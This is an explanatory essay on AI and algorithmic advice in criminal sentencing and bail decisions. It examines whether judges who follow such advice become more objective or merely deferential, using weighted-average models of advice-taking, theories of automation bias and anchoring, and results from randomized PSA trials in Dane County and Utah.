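# Whether AI Sentencing Advice Makes Judges More Objective or More Deferential, and How to Tell

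## AI advice in sentencing and two readings of the judge who follows it

In several countries, judges see an algorithm's output before they pass sentence or decide on bail. The output may be a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to commit another crime, a suggested sentence, or, in a few courts, a memo or draft written by a language model. All of these count as advice, meaning algorithmic output that a judge sees before deciding and is free to reject. Lawyers and researchers disagree about how advice affects judges. When sentences move closer to the advice and to one another, some people think judges are becoming more objective, while others think they are deferring to a machine.

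Suppose a man has pleaded guilty to stealing from his employer over two years. The judge has read the charges and leans toward a year in jail. She then opens the presentence report, a background file on the offender, and finds that a risk tool has rated him unlikely to reoffend. She gives him probation.

On the objectivity reading, the flag helped her correct a mistake. His betrayal of a trusting employer was so vivid that she had assumed he would reoffend, which does not follow from the offence being bad. After seeing the estimate, she reconsidered his age, clean record and steady work, and decided that jail would protect nobody. On the deference reading, she saw the word "low" and stopped reading. Four pages later, the file records that money has gone missing at his new job too, but the algorithm could not take this into account and she never saw it. Deference here means following advice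 without weighing how reliable it is or whether the facts of the case contradict it.

The sentence is probation either way, so a researcher who has only the court's records will see a low score and a lenient sentence, and count one more case in which the judge's decision matched the tool's advice. Asking the judge may not help much, since a judge who stopped reading can still sincerely believe that she weighed everything.

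### From points to recommendations

The tools most courts have for sentencing are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found that most risk tools in use rest on old statistical methods, not machine learning. The maker of COMPAS, a commercial tool prominent in American courts, discloses little about how it works, for example, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it got something close to a weighted sum. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court opinion that allowed judges to see COMPAS scores at sentencing, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that judges receive three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

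Such tools distinguish people who reoffend from those who don't moderately well. A common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 for sentencing tools in the larger validation studies.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool simple enough to work out on paper. *Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2020) lists all the points. For example, a 21-year-old defendant might face a nonviolent charge and have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past year. Toward the score for a new arrest, his age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1. These 7 points convert to a 5 on a six-point scale.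 Toward the score for missing court, the pending charge and the conviction add 1 point each and the missed date adds 2. These 4 points convert to a 4. The tool does not consider his job, his family or the strength of the evidence.

The two scores are only predictions, so somebody has to decide what should happen to a person with a 5. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other officials decides this by filling in a grid. On the grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, this defendant's two scores meet at risk level 4 out of 5, and the recommendation is release under intensive supervision. Without the pending charge he would be at level 3, with standard supervision. Another city could fill in the same boxes differently without changing the statistics.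 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise argue that setting any cut-off, such as whether a 35% chance of reoffending is "high risk", is a question of values that data cannot settle. A judge who defers to a label therefore defers to somebody's view of how much risk is tolerable as well as to a prediction.

Some AI systems recommend a specific sentence. In February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, passed the country's first AI-assisted sentences, according to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020). For one man who had possessed 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, the system drew on cases from 2014 to 2019 and recommended nine months in jail, which the magistrate imposed. The defence lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected that the system "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing", according to Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary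 makes history*. The recommendation may have influenced the magistrate, or the magistrate may have chosen nine months anyway. Judges followed the system in a third of cases, according to a Khazanah Research Institute analysis reported in SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022).

Language models are the newest source of advice for judges, who so far use them mostly outside criminal sentencing. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 United States federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and legal research was the most common use. *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that about half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County began trying a tool called Learned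 Hand in February 2026. It summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, and the court's contract includes a plan to test it in criminal divisions. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, is uneasy about the drafts, and told the Los Angeles Times that even a human clerk's draft "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position (*AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, 2026).

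Whether a model's text counts as advice on a decision depends on when the judge receives it. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a process in Shenzhen, China, in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. Because these reasons come after the initial decision, they are not advice on it, though they could still make a weak decision look well reasoned. The arrangement may spread, since dozens more Chinese cities are to get the Shenzhen court's system, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026).

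### What courts hoped to fix

One motive for introducing AI sentencing advice was to reduce disparity, the differences between judges' sentences in similar cases. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) presents the Malaysian system as an attempt at parity. Bradley recounts a further reason in the United States, where the American Bar Association urged states to adopt risk tools partly because prison can make low-risk offenders worse by putting them among high-risk ones.

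Evidence supports the complaint about unaided judges, though much of it comes from outside sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges differed enormously even though the courts had assigned cases at random, so the mix of cases could not explain the gap. Other researchers found that judges tend to alternate their decisions, as if a run of similar ones made the opposite one due. This is the gambler's fallacy, and it means that the decision in one applicant's case depends slightly on the decision in the previous one.

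In a 2018 study of bail decisions described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court or commit a crime, and compared its predictions with what judges had done. Judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. The extra people jailed by stricter judges came from across the risk range, not just the top. Judges also tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the current charge was serious. In simulation, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These are upper figures for a machine-learning model that no court was using, and they are little evidence of what would happen if judges used a simpler tool.

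### The case for each reading

Results like Kleinberg's support the objectivity reading. If judges misrank people by risk in a predictable way, even a plain weighted sum can contain information they have missed. A judge who moves toward the algorithm's advice is then treating it as a sensible person would treat a second opinion with a better record than her own. She need not audit the tool in every case, provided she has some idea how good it is. Frequent agreement with the advice does not count against her. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which decision and advice match, will be high for any competent judge with competent advice, and much of that agreement would exist even if she had never seen the advice. On this reading, she must still stay alert to private information, meaning relevant facts that she can see and the algorithm cannot, and override the advice when those facts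 justify it.

Defenders of the deference reading argue that judges have long files and short hearings, and that a score looks more conclusive than a page of family history. Agreeing with the tool is also safer, because a judge who is lenient to someone with a high score may have to answer for it publicly if that person reoffends. Judges relied on other people's recommendations well before the software existed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail judges who claimed to consider a wide range of factors but whose decisions appeared to rest almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. It is also hard to assess the reliability of a tool that nobody can explain. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that when the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the Loomis case, the justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. If this reading is right, sentences grow more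 alike because judges have stopped looking at how the cases differ.

Real figures, like the imaginary judge, can fit both readings. In Shanghai, judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors had prepared with AI support and 65.6% of those prepared without it, according to the University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026). The researchers see signs of greater consistency, but they also report from their fieldwork that prosecutors who see the software's number first find it very hard to depart from it. They call this anchoring, the pull of a number seen before judging. Experimenters have produced it in legal professionals even with irrelevant numbers. The two percentages do not establish that the software changed any judge's mind, because prosecutors may have used it more in routine cases. Measuring influence, meaning how much showing the advice changes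 decisions, requires comparing similar cases with and without it.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence, is one cause of deference. Fear of blame is another, and it can lead a judge to defer even after reading the whole file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of child-welfare screening, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a judge imprisons a woman because of a high score, although the file shows that a clerk entered someone else's convictions. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the judge in the theft case never reached the page about the missing money. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people who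 have seen a tool make mistakes start to ignore it, even when it remains more accurate than they are.

It is unclear which of these to expect from judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit or identifying an illness, where a person could in principle find out the right answer. Aversion is more common with forecasts of behaviour, such as the risk of reoffending, where every forecaster makes mistakes. Time pressure and complicated tasks encourage over-reliance, while having to answer to the public reduces it, and judges work under all of these conditions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the studies so far show modest effects, many overrides and no general over-reliance. Their conclusion gives some reason to doubt the broadest form of the deference reading, but the studies cover only a handful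 of tools, nearly all American, and an average can hide some judges who defer among others who resist the advice.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Part of the dispute is about what "objective" means. People call a decision objective when any judge would have reached it in the same case. They also use the word when irrelevant matters, such as the defendant's looks or the judge's previous case, didn't affect the decision. Sometimes they just mean that the decision was correct.

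Judges can easily be consistent, free from irrelevant influences or correct without being all three. If every judge in a court copied a faulty score, their sentences would be consistent and unaffected by mood, but wrong. Two judges who each consider only what matters may still disagree, because one is more concerned about jailing people who would not have reoffended and the other about releasing people who will. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that such a difference need not be a bias. Correctness can even conflict with freedom from irrelevant influences. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, complained that COMPAS took gender into account. Bradley answered that this made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. Many people would say that a defendant's gender should not affect a sentence, however well it predicts reoffending.

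### What bail evidence can show about sentencing

Much of the best evidence on how judges use advice comes from bail decisions, including the first randomised field trial of a risk tool, the PSA. Bail suits researchers because the judge's question is narrow. In the courts that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. Researchers can observe how released defendants behaved but not what jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem that also affects research on sentencing.

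A sentence serves more purposes than a bail decision. Bradley lists deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping the offender away from the public, and notes that the risk of future crime has no bearing on what somebody deserves for a past one. A person with no criminal record who commits a grave act of violence may score very low on the PSA, as its own guide warns. A sentencing judge can fully believe that score and still choose prison, so the override is not evidence of algorithm aversion or a bad forecast. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem. The decision serves aims that the prediction leaves out, so researchers cannot infer the judge's estimate of risk from the sentence. Bail studies can therefore show a lot about how judges respond to a risk score, but much less about whether a sentencing judge was right to follow one.

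In its 2016 Loomis ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores at sentencing but limited how they could use them. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the trial judge named the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required written warnings with such scores, including that the maker keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies question the tool's treatment of minority offenders. The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. This is hard to distinguish from a use the court permitted, which is diverting a low-risk offender who would otherwise go to prison, as happened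 to the man who stole from his employer.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to draw the line in a concurring opinion, writing that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. That distinction is close to the difference between the two readings, and it depends mostly on the judge's private reasoning. The trial judge later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The justices accepted this, together with a transcript that gave other reasons for the sentence. Nobody could test the judge's claim by sentencing Loomis again without the score.

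## What each explanation predicts, and why smaller disparities cannot decide between them

A court cannot rerun a case without the risk score, but it can compare how different judges sentence similar cases. If judges mix their own views with a tool's advice, their sentences grow closer together just as much when the advice is bad as when it is good. A fall in disparity after a tool is introduced therefore does not show whether judges have become more objective or more deferential, though the tool's supporters will probably call it progress.

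### Averaging a judge with a tool

Psychologists often describe advice-taking as a weighted average of what a person would have decided alone and what the adviser suggested. For a prison term in months:

final sentence = (1 − w) × own view + w × advice

The weight a judge puts on the advice, w, is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she copies it. If she would have given 48 months on her own, the tool recommends 30 and she settles on 39, she has moved 9 of the 18 months toward the advice, so w is 0.5.

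The formula describes the judge's final sentence but not how she reached it. It also fits some kinds of advice better than others. A judge can average a risk score only with her own estimate of the risk, which is just one of the things that determine her sentence. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* warns that a mean weight across cases can hide a mixture of strategies. For example, judges with a mean w of 0.5 may be copying the advice half the time and ignoring it the other half.

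Suppose all the judges in a court see the same advice in a case and give it the same weight, w. Each judge's sentence then includes the same term, w × advice, which cancels out when we compare any two judges. The gap between them shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, regardless of the quality of the advice. Disparity would fall by the same factor if the court replaced the advice with a random number and every judge gave that number the same weight.

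In a hypothetical case where the right sentence is 36 months, three judges would give 24, 36 and 48 months. Each uses a w of 0.5.

| | Lenient judge | Middle judge | Strict judge | Gap, highest to lowest | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 24 | 36 | 48 | 24 | 96 |
| Advice of 30 months | 27 | 33 | 39 | 12 | 33 |
| Advice of 60 months | 42 | 48 | 54 | 12 | 168 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances from 36, so large mistakes count heavily. The gap halves in both cases, but the error falls by about two-thirds when the advice is 30 and rises by three-quarters when it is 60.

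The error has two parts, one from the judges' disagreement and one from any mistake they share. Disagreement accounts for all 96 points at the start and for 24 after either piece of advice. The shared mistake is the distance between the judges' average sentence and 36 months. The advice of 30 makes it 3 months, adding 9 points, and the advice of 60 makes it 12 months, adding 144. On these numbers, the advice could be wrong by almost 17 months in either direction before the judges would do better without it.

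A court can use its own files to calculate how much its judges' sentences differ, but not how far they are from the right sentence, because no file records what that is. Convergence can also remove a useful warning. Sentences of 24 and 48 months for the same conduct might prompt someone to investigate, whereas sentences of 42, 48 and 54 months would suggest that the judges largely agree, even if all three are too long. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites research by Fügener and colleagues, who found that following AI advice too closely can reduce the diversity of people's opinions and make a group's decisions worse.

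### When a high weight is the right one

Like shrinking disparity, a high weight on the advice (w) is weak evidence of deference, because the right weight depends on how good the advice is compared with the judge's own judgment.

Imagine that the judge's errors typically spread 10 months around the right sentence and the tool's spread 5. Neither is biased toward harshness or leniency, and their errors are independent, meaning that the tool's mistake in a case gives no clue to the judge's. Squaring the spreads gives error variances of 100 and 25. If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the variance of her final error is

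(1 − w)² × 100 + w² × 25

and the weight that makes this smallest is

best w = variance of own error / (variance of own error + variance of advice error)

which here is 100 / 125, or 0.8. The variance is then 20, so her typical error is about 4.5 months, better than she or the tool could manage alone. At a w of 0.5 the variance is 31, and she would have done better to copy the tool. The same is true of any weight below 0.6. Economists have used this way of combining estimates since Bates and Granger's 1969 work on predicting airline passenger numbers, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010).

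Now suppose the court changes its records system, and faulty data increases the tool's errors from 5 months to 20. The best w drops to 0.2. A judge who stays at 0.8, which was ideal before the change, will have a typical error of about 16 months, much worse than the 10 she would have had without advice. Deference therefore means that w doesn't fall when the advice is unreliable or the facts of the case contradict it.

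This definition makes deference a matter of degree, since a judge may lower the weight she gives to advice by less than she should. People in experiments generally respond to an adviser's quality, but weakly. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets in which people made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. By the formula, an adviser whose errors are twice as large as one's own deserves a weight of 20%, and one whose errors are half as large deserves 80%. Not all the datasets involve differences that big, but a range from 32% to 48% looks narrow.

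Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. They asked 89 people to judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers, and calculated the best possible use of the advice on every trial. Participants did adjust to the different advisers, but they gave their own judgments too much weight. They also didn't consistently apply their general knowledge of an adviser to individual trials. A judge with the same weakness might know that a tool performs badly for young defendants and still give its score the usual weight when sentencing a 19-year-old.

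Some researchers instead define over-reliance by how much weight a person gives the advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use "automation bias" for giving an AI's information too much weight relative to one's own and "automation neglect" for giving it too little. This definition works in radiology because the researchers could compare each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five specialists. Sentencing has no such standard, so nobody can calculate the best w for a sentence. Researchers can still observe whether the weight a judge gives the advice changes when the advice gets worse.

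A steady weight isn't always a fault, though. Even statisticians with long records of past forecasts struggle to estimate the best weights, and they often do better with a plain average. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) attributes this to errors in estimating the weights. A judge has far less to go on, since she rarely learns whether a sentence was right. If she has no idea how reliable a tool is, a w of about a half may be her most sensible choice. It is fair to call her deferential only if she could have noticed a sign of trouble, such as a warning about the data or a page in the file that contradicts the score.

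### When judge and tool share their mistakes

The best-weight formula assumes that the tool's errors and the judge's are independent, which is doubtful in a courtroom. Both look at the defendant's age, charges and criminal record. If the record is missing a conviction, both will be too lenient.

Shared errors can change the best weight a lot. If the error spreads stay at 10 months for the judge and 5 for the tool, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best w rises from 0.8 to 1. On average, the judge should then copy the tool, because her own view adds nothing. If the spreads are swapped, so that the judge is more accurate, the best w is 0. At higher correlations, the best w falls outside the range from 0 to 1, as Claeskens and colleagues note. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that the correlation is so difficult to estimate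 that forecasters have often got better results by ignoring it.

People tend to overlook when two opinions rest on the same evidence. Suppose a judge reads that a defendant has three earlier convictions and leans toward prison, then sees a high risk score and feels surer. If the score is high mainly because of those same convictions, she has counted them twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically. In the model, when the person already knows little of the AI's information, the advice helps even people who make it. When the overlap is moderate, weak AI makes their decisions worse and only fairly capable AI improves them. When the overlap is large, the best arrangement is always for one of the two to decide alone.

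Double-counting is a problem for the objectivity explanation because it doesn't require laziness or awe of computers. A judge can read every page, think hard about the score and still give it too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

### Recorded facts, private facts and noise

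A single w also does not show which parts of the judge's own view the advice displaces. To separate them, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation is useful. X is the facts on record, such as age, charges and criminal history, which both the algorithm and the judge can use. U is the private information, meaning facts that only the judge sees, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. ε is noise, meaning things that affect the judge but reveal little or nothing about the defendant, such as the judge's tiredness.

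Y is the outcome to predict, such as a new arrest. The algorithm predicts Ŷ_M = f(X), and the judge predicts Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the ways they turn information into a prediction. The judge's decision is D_H when she works alone and D_H+M when she has the algorithm's advice.

In these terms, a judge becomes more objective if the advice weakens the effect of ε on her decision, or helps her treat X more consistently, while U keeps its proper effect. She becomes more deferential if U loses its effect as well. Both changes make sentences more alike among defendants with the same X, which is another reason why smaller disparities cannot show which one has occurred.

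Two men who stole from their employers are the same age and have the same charges and record, but money has also gone missing at the second man's new job. Working alone, the judge would give him 12 months more than the first man, and on a bad afternoon her tiredness would add another 4. The tool gives the same advice for both men because its only input is X. If she averages her view with the advice at a w of 0.5, the missing money adds 6 months and the tiredness adds 2, so the tool has halved both her noise and her response to a relevant fact. A judge who used the tool well would use it to reduce the noise in how she weighs the recorded facts, then add the full 12 months for the missing money. In effect, her w would be lower in the second man's case than in the first.

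U and ε are harder to tell apart in a real hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count expressions of remorse as private information and demeanour as noise, but a judge learns about remorse largely from demeanour. If judges stop responding to tears after a court introduces a tool, observers may disagree about whether the judges are ignoring a relevant fact or a performance. A study can avoid the problem by relying on facts whose relevance nobody disputes, such as proof that a conviction on the record belongs to someone else.

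### Seven reasons to end up near the advice

Judges may give weight to AI advice for several reasons, but only learning from information fits well with the view that the advice makes them more objective. A judge who learns this way treats the score as evidence about the defendant, considers how good that evidence is, and combines it with everything else she knows.

Under the inattention explanation, the judge reads less once a score has left her fairly sure, because the remaining pages seem less worth the effort. Skimming can be reasonable in a single case, since time is limited, but it means that she will miss the facts that ought to have changed her mind. *Human and machine* examines how machine predictions affect decision-makers who face this kind of mental limit.

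An anchored judge who sees "60 months" starts from 60 and adjusts too little, wherever the number came from. People also anchor on their own first estimates, which *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists as one reason they take too little advice. Anchoring should therefore increase the weight a judge gives to advice she sees before forming a view and reduce the weight she gives to advice she sees afterwards.

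Trust in machines means giving a computer's output more weight than the same output would get from a probation officer with an equally good record. If the computer has the better record, a judge who gives its output more weight is just learning from that record.

Researchers often use "automation bias" for a blend of trust and inattention, and *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), describes anchoring as a facet of it too. A court that finds automation bias still needs to know what is causing it, because the remedies differ. Making judges read the file first might cure inattention but would do little about excessive faith in computers.

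A judge can also know that the advice is probably wrong and follow it to protect herself. McLaughlin and Spiess model this with a bail example. Suppose the judge thinks that releasing someone who goes on to offend is three times as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't have. She should then release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. Now the tool recommends jail, and she knows that if she overrides it and the person offends, there will be an inquiry. If the inquiry makes a bad release four times as bad for her instead of three, her cut-off drops from 25% to 20%. She will then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 22%, whom she would have released without the recommendation.

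The pressure probably pushes judges mostly toward caution. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for an extra penalty on needless caution, but a judge who jails a harmless person against the tool's advice will rarely face proof of the mistake.

Obedience to court rules can look like deference to the advice in the records. A rule may require judges to give written reasons or get a second signature whenever they depart from the advice. At the child-welfare hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, for example, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close certain high-scoring cases without an investigation. Someone who follows such a rule may have read the whole file and may disagree with the advice. Whoever wrote the rule is then partly responsible for the decision.

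The last mechanism, selective use, fits neither reading. The judge follows advice that matches her existing leaning and ignores the rest. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes one version, "selective adherence", in which officials adopt an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. Selective use can widen disparities. If the three judges in the worked example see advice of 60 months and only the strict one follows it, their sentences become 24, 36 and 60 months, and the gap between the shortest and longest grows from 24 months to 36.

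### What each mechanism predicts

The following predictions assume that each mechanism operates alone. "Weight" means the judge's weight on the advice.

| Mechanism | Advice is wrong | Case facts contradict it | Same advice, different source label | Heavier workload | More time on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from information | Follows until she sees signs of error | Weight falls | Weight changes only if the sources' records differ | Weight rises somewhat | Weight moves toward what the tool's record justifies |
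| Inattention | Follows | Misses facts that take effort to find | Little change | Weight rises strongly | Weight may rise as skimming becomes a habit |
| Anchoring | Moves partway, even toward an irrelevant number | Adjusts, but too little | No change | Weight may rise | Little change |
| Trust in machines | Follows | Doubts the facts before the tool | Weight is higher for a machine than for a person | Weight may rise | Weight falls after visible mistakes |
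| Protection from blame | Follows, mainly when the advice is cautious | Notices, but departs only with a reason that critics would accept | Weight is higher for any source with official standing | Little change | Weight falls as her position becomes secure |
| Obedience to court rules | Follows where the rule requires it | Departs where the rule allows it | Weight depends on the source's legal status | Weight rises if departing means paperwork | Weight changes when the rule does |
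| Selective use | Follows if it suits her leaning | Counts the facts that suit her leaning | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Giving judges wrong advice won't by itself show why they follow it. They may be inattentive, anchored by the number, trusting, frightened or obedient, and even a judge who is carefully learning from the advice will follow it if nothing suggests that it is wrong. Including case facts that contradict the advice is more informative, particularly if researchers also check what the judge noticed. An inattentive judge won't recall those facts afterwards, whereas one who fears blame will. Changing the stated source of the advice while keeping the recommended sentence the same should distinguish trust in machines from anchoring.

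Workload is a weaker test of deference than it seems. Hurrying makes a judge's own view less reliable, which gives her a good reason to rely more on the tool, so greater reliance when she is busy doesn't show that she has stopped thinking. If her error spread grows from 10 months to 15 and the tool's stays at 5, the best w rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The effect of time pressure on reliance is also uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues found greater reliance among hurried pathologists, but they report that earlier studies found effects in both directions.

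Time on the job is just as ambiguous, partly because it can mean years on the bench or time spent using the tool. A judge's own errors may shrink with more years on the bench, and if they shrink from 10 months to 5, the best w falls from 0.8 to 0.5. As she uses the tool for longer, she may learn how good it is, and the weight she gives it could then rise or fall. Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Experience may have made them less impressed by computers or less in need of help.

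Several mechanisms can operate in the same judge and may offset one another. A judge might have too much faith in computers but also cling to her first view of a case. The two tendencies might happen to balance at a w of 0.8, the best weight for a tool with errors of 5 months. Her sentences would then be as accurate as those of a colleague who had worked out how reliable the tool was. The court would discover the difference only if the tool's errors grew to 20 months and the colleague gave it less weight while she did not.

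## Measuring how far advice changes decisions

A court needs to know whether a tool's advice changed any of a judge's decisions before it asks why she follows the advice. How often she agrees with the tool doesn't show this, because they can agree by chance. Suppose the judge and the tool would each release 90% of defendants, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. Both will choose release in 81% of cases and jail in 1%, so they will agree in 82% of cases even if she never sees the tool's advice.

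Comparing courts or periods with and without a tool helps a little, but laws, judges and caseloads also differ between them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 non-randomised studies that found somewhat less incarceration where courts used risk tools. Its authors thought more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

A better method is to randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe this method using two possible decisions for every case. D(0) is the decision the judge would make without the advice, and D(1) is the decision she would make in the same case with it. The advice's influence is the difference between them. Suppose the tool recommends probation. If D(0) is jail and D(1) is probation, the advice changed the decision. If both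 are probation, the advice had no effect, even though the records show that the judge agreed with the tool.

Nobody can observe a judge's decision in the same case both with and without advice. But if chance determines which cases come with advice, the two groups will be alike on average, and the decisions in one group show roughly what would have happened in the other. Researchers work out the tool's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge doesn't see it. The baseline is how often judges' decisions match the recommendation when they haven't seen it, and any increase when they have is the advice's average effect on agreement.

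### Dane County: a harsher tool than the judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised field trial of the PSA, at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In all cases the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the lawyers described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

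The main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go free on a promise to return to court. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 people's first arrests. This is how often the judge chose each option, by what the tool recommended:

| | Tool: signature bond | Tool: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without the advice (943 cases) | | |
| Judge: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
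| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| With the advice (948 cases) | | |
| Judge: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

Without the advice, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 659 cases (510 + 149), or 69.9%. With it, they matched in 716, or 75.5%. The difference is 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. Most of the matches would therefore have occurred without the advice. Some were coincidence, since decisions and recommendations with these rates of cash bail would match in about 57% of cases if they were unrelated.

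The harsh recommendations seem to have moved the judge more than the lenient ones. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43.3% of cases without the advice and 51.6% with it, a rise of 8.3 points. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one in 85.1% of cases without the advice and 88.6% with it, a smaller rise that could easily be due to chance.

These two movements almost cancel out in the totals. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so a researcher who looked only at the overall use of cash bail would conclude that the advice had no effect. Imai and colleagues found little average effect when they compared the decisions this way. To detect influence in both directions, researchers have to compare each decision with the recommendation in that case.

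The trial continued until the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the final report, describes modest shifts toward the recommendations and gives one example in detail. (The DMF is the local grid that turns PSA scores into recommendations.) Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, the share who received signature bonds fell from 58% without the printout to 45% with it. Bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%.

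The changed decisions had no detectable effect on rearrest, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. For example, 28% of people were rearrested in the group with the advice and 27% in the group without it. Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low ones. The other is that bail seemed to make little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail.

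If that estimate is right, the unchanged outcomes are very weak evidence about how the judge used the advice. If the advice changed 6% of decisions and 5% of defendants respond to bail, it would change defendants' behaviour in about three cases per thousand, far too few to detect in the trial.

### Utah: a more lenient tool than the judges

A second bail trial, in four Utah counties, was about five times as large. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests. The researchers randomised by defendant, so judges either always or never saw the PSA for a given person. There was no hearing, so judges heard nothing from the defendant or any lawyer. They logged in to an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and, in about half the cases, the PSA. They could also search for the person's criminal record.

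Without the advice, the judge's decision and the tool's recommendation were both release without bail in 13.3% of cases and both a stricter option in about 29.0%, so they matched in about 42.3%. With the advice, the figures were 18.0% and about 30.3%, so they matched in about 48.3%. This rise of 6 percentage points has a standard error of roughly 1 point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nearly all of the change came from lenient recommendations. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that judges followed at each site, with changes calculated before rounding.

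| | Without the advice | With the advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, all cases | 69.9% | 75.5% | +5.6 |
| Tool recommended release without bail | 85.1% | 88.6% | +3.4 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 |
| Utah, all cases | 42.3% | 48.3% | +6.0 |
| Tool recommended release without bail | 20.2% | 28.1% | +7.9 |
| Tool recommended a stricter option | 85.3% | 84.4% | −0.9 |

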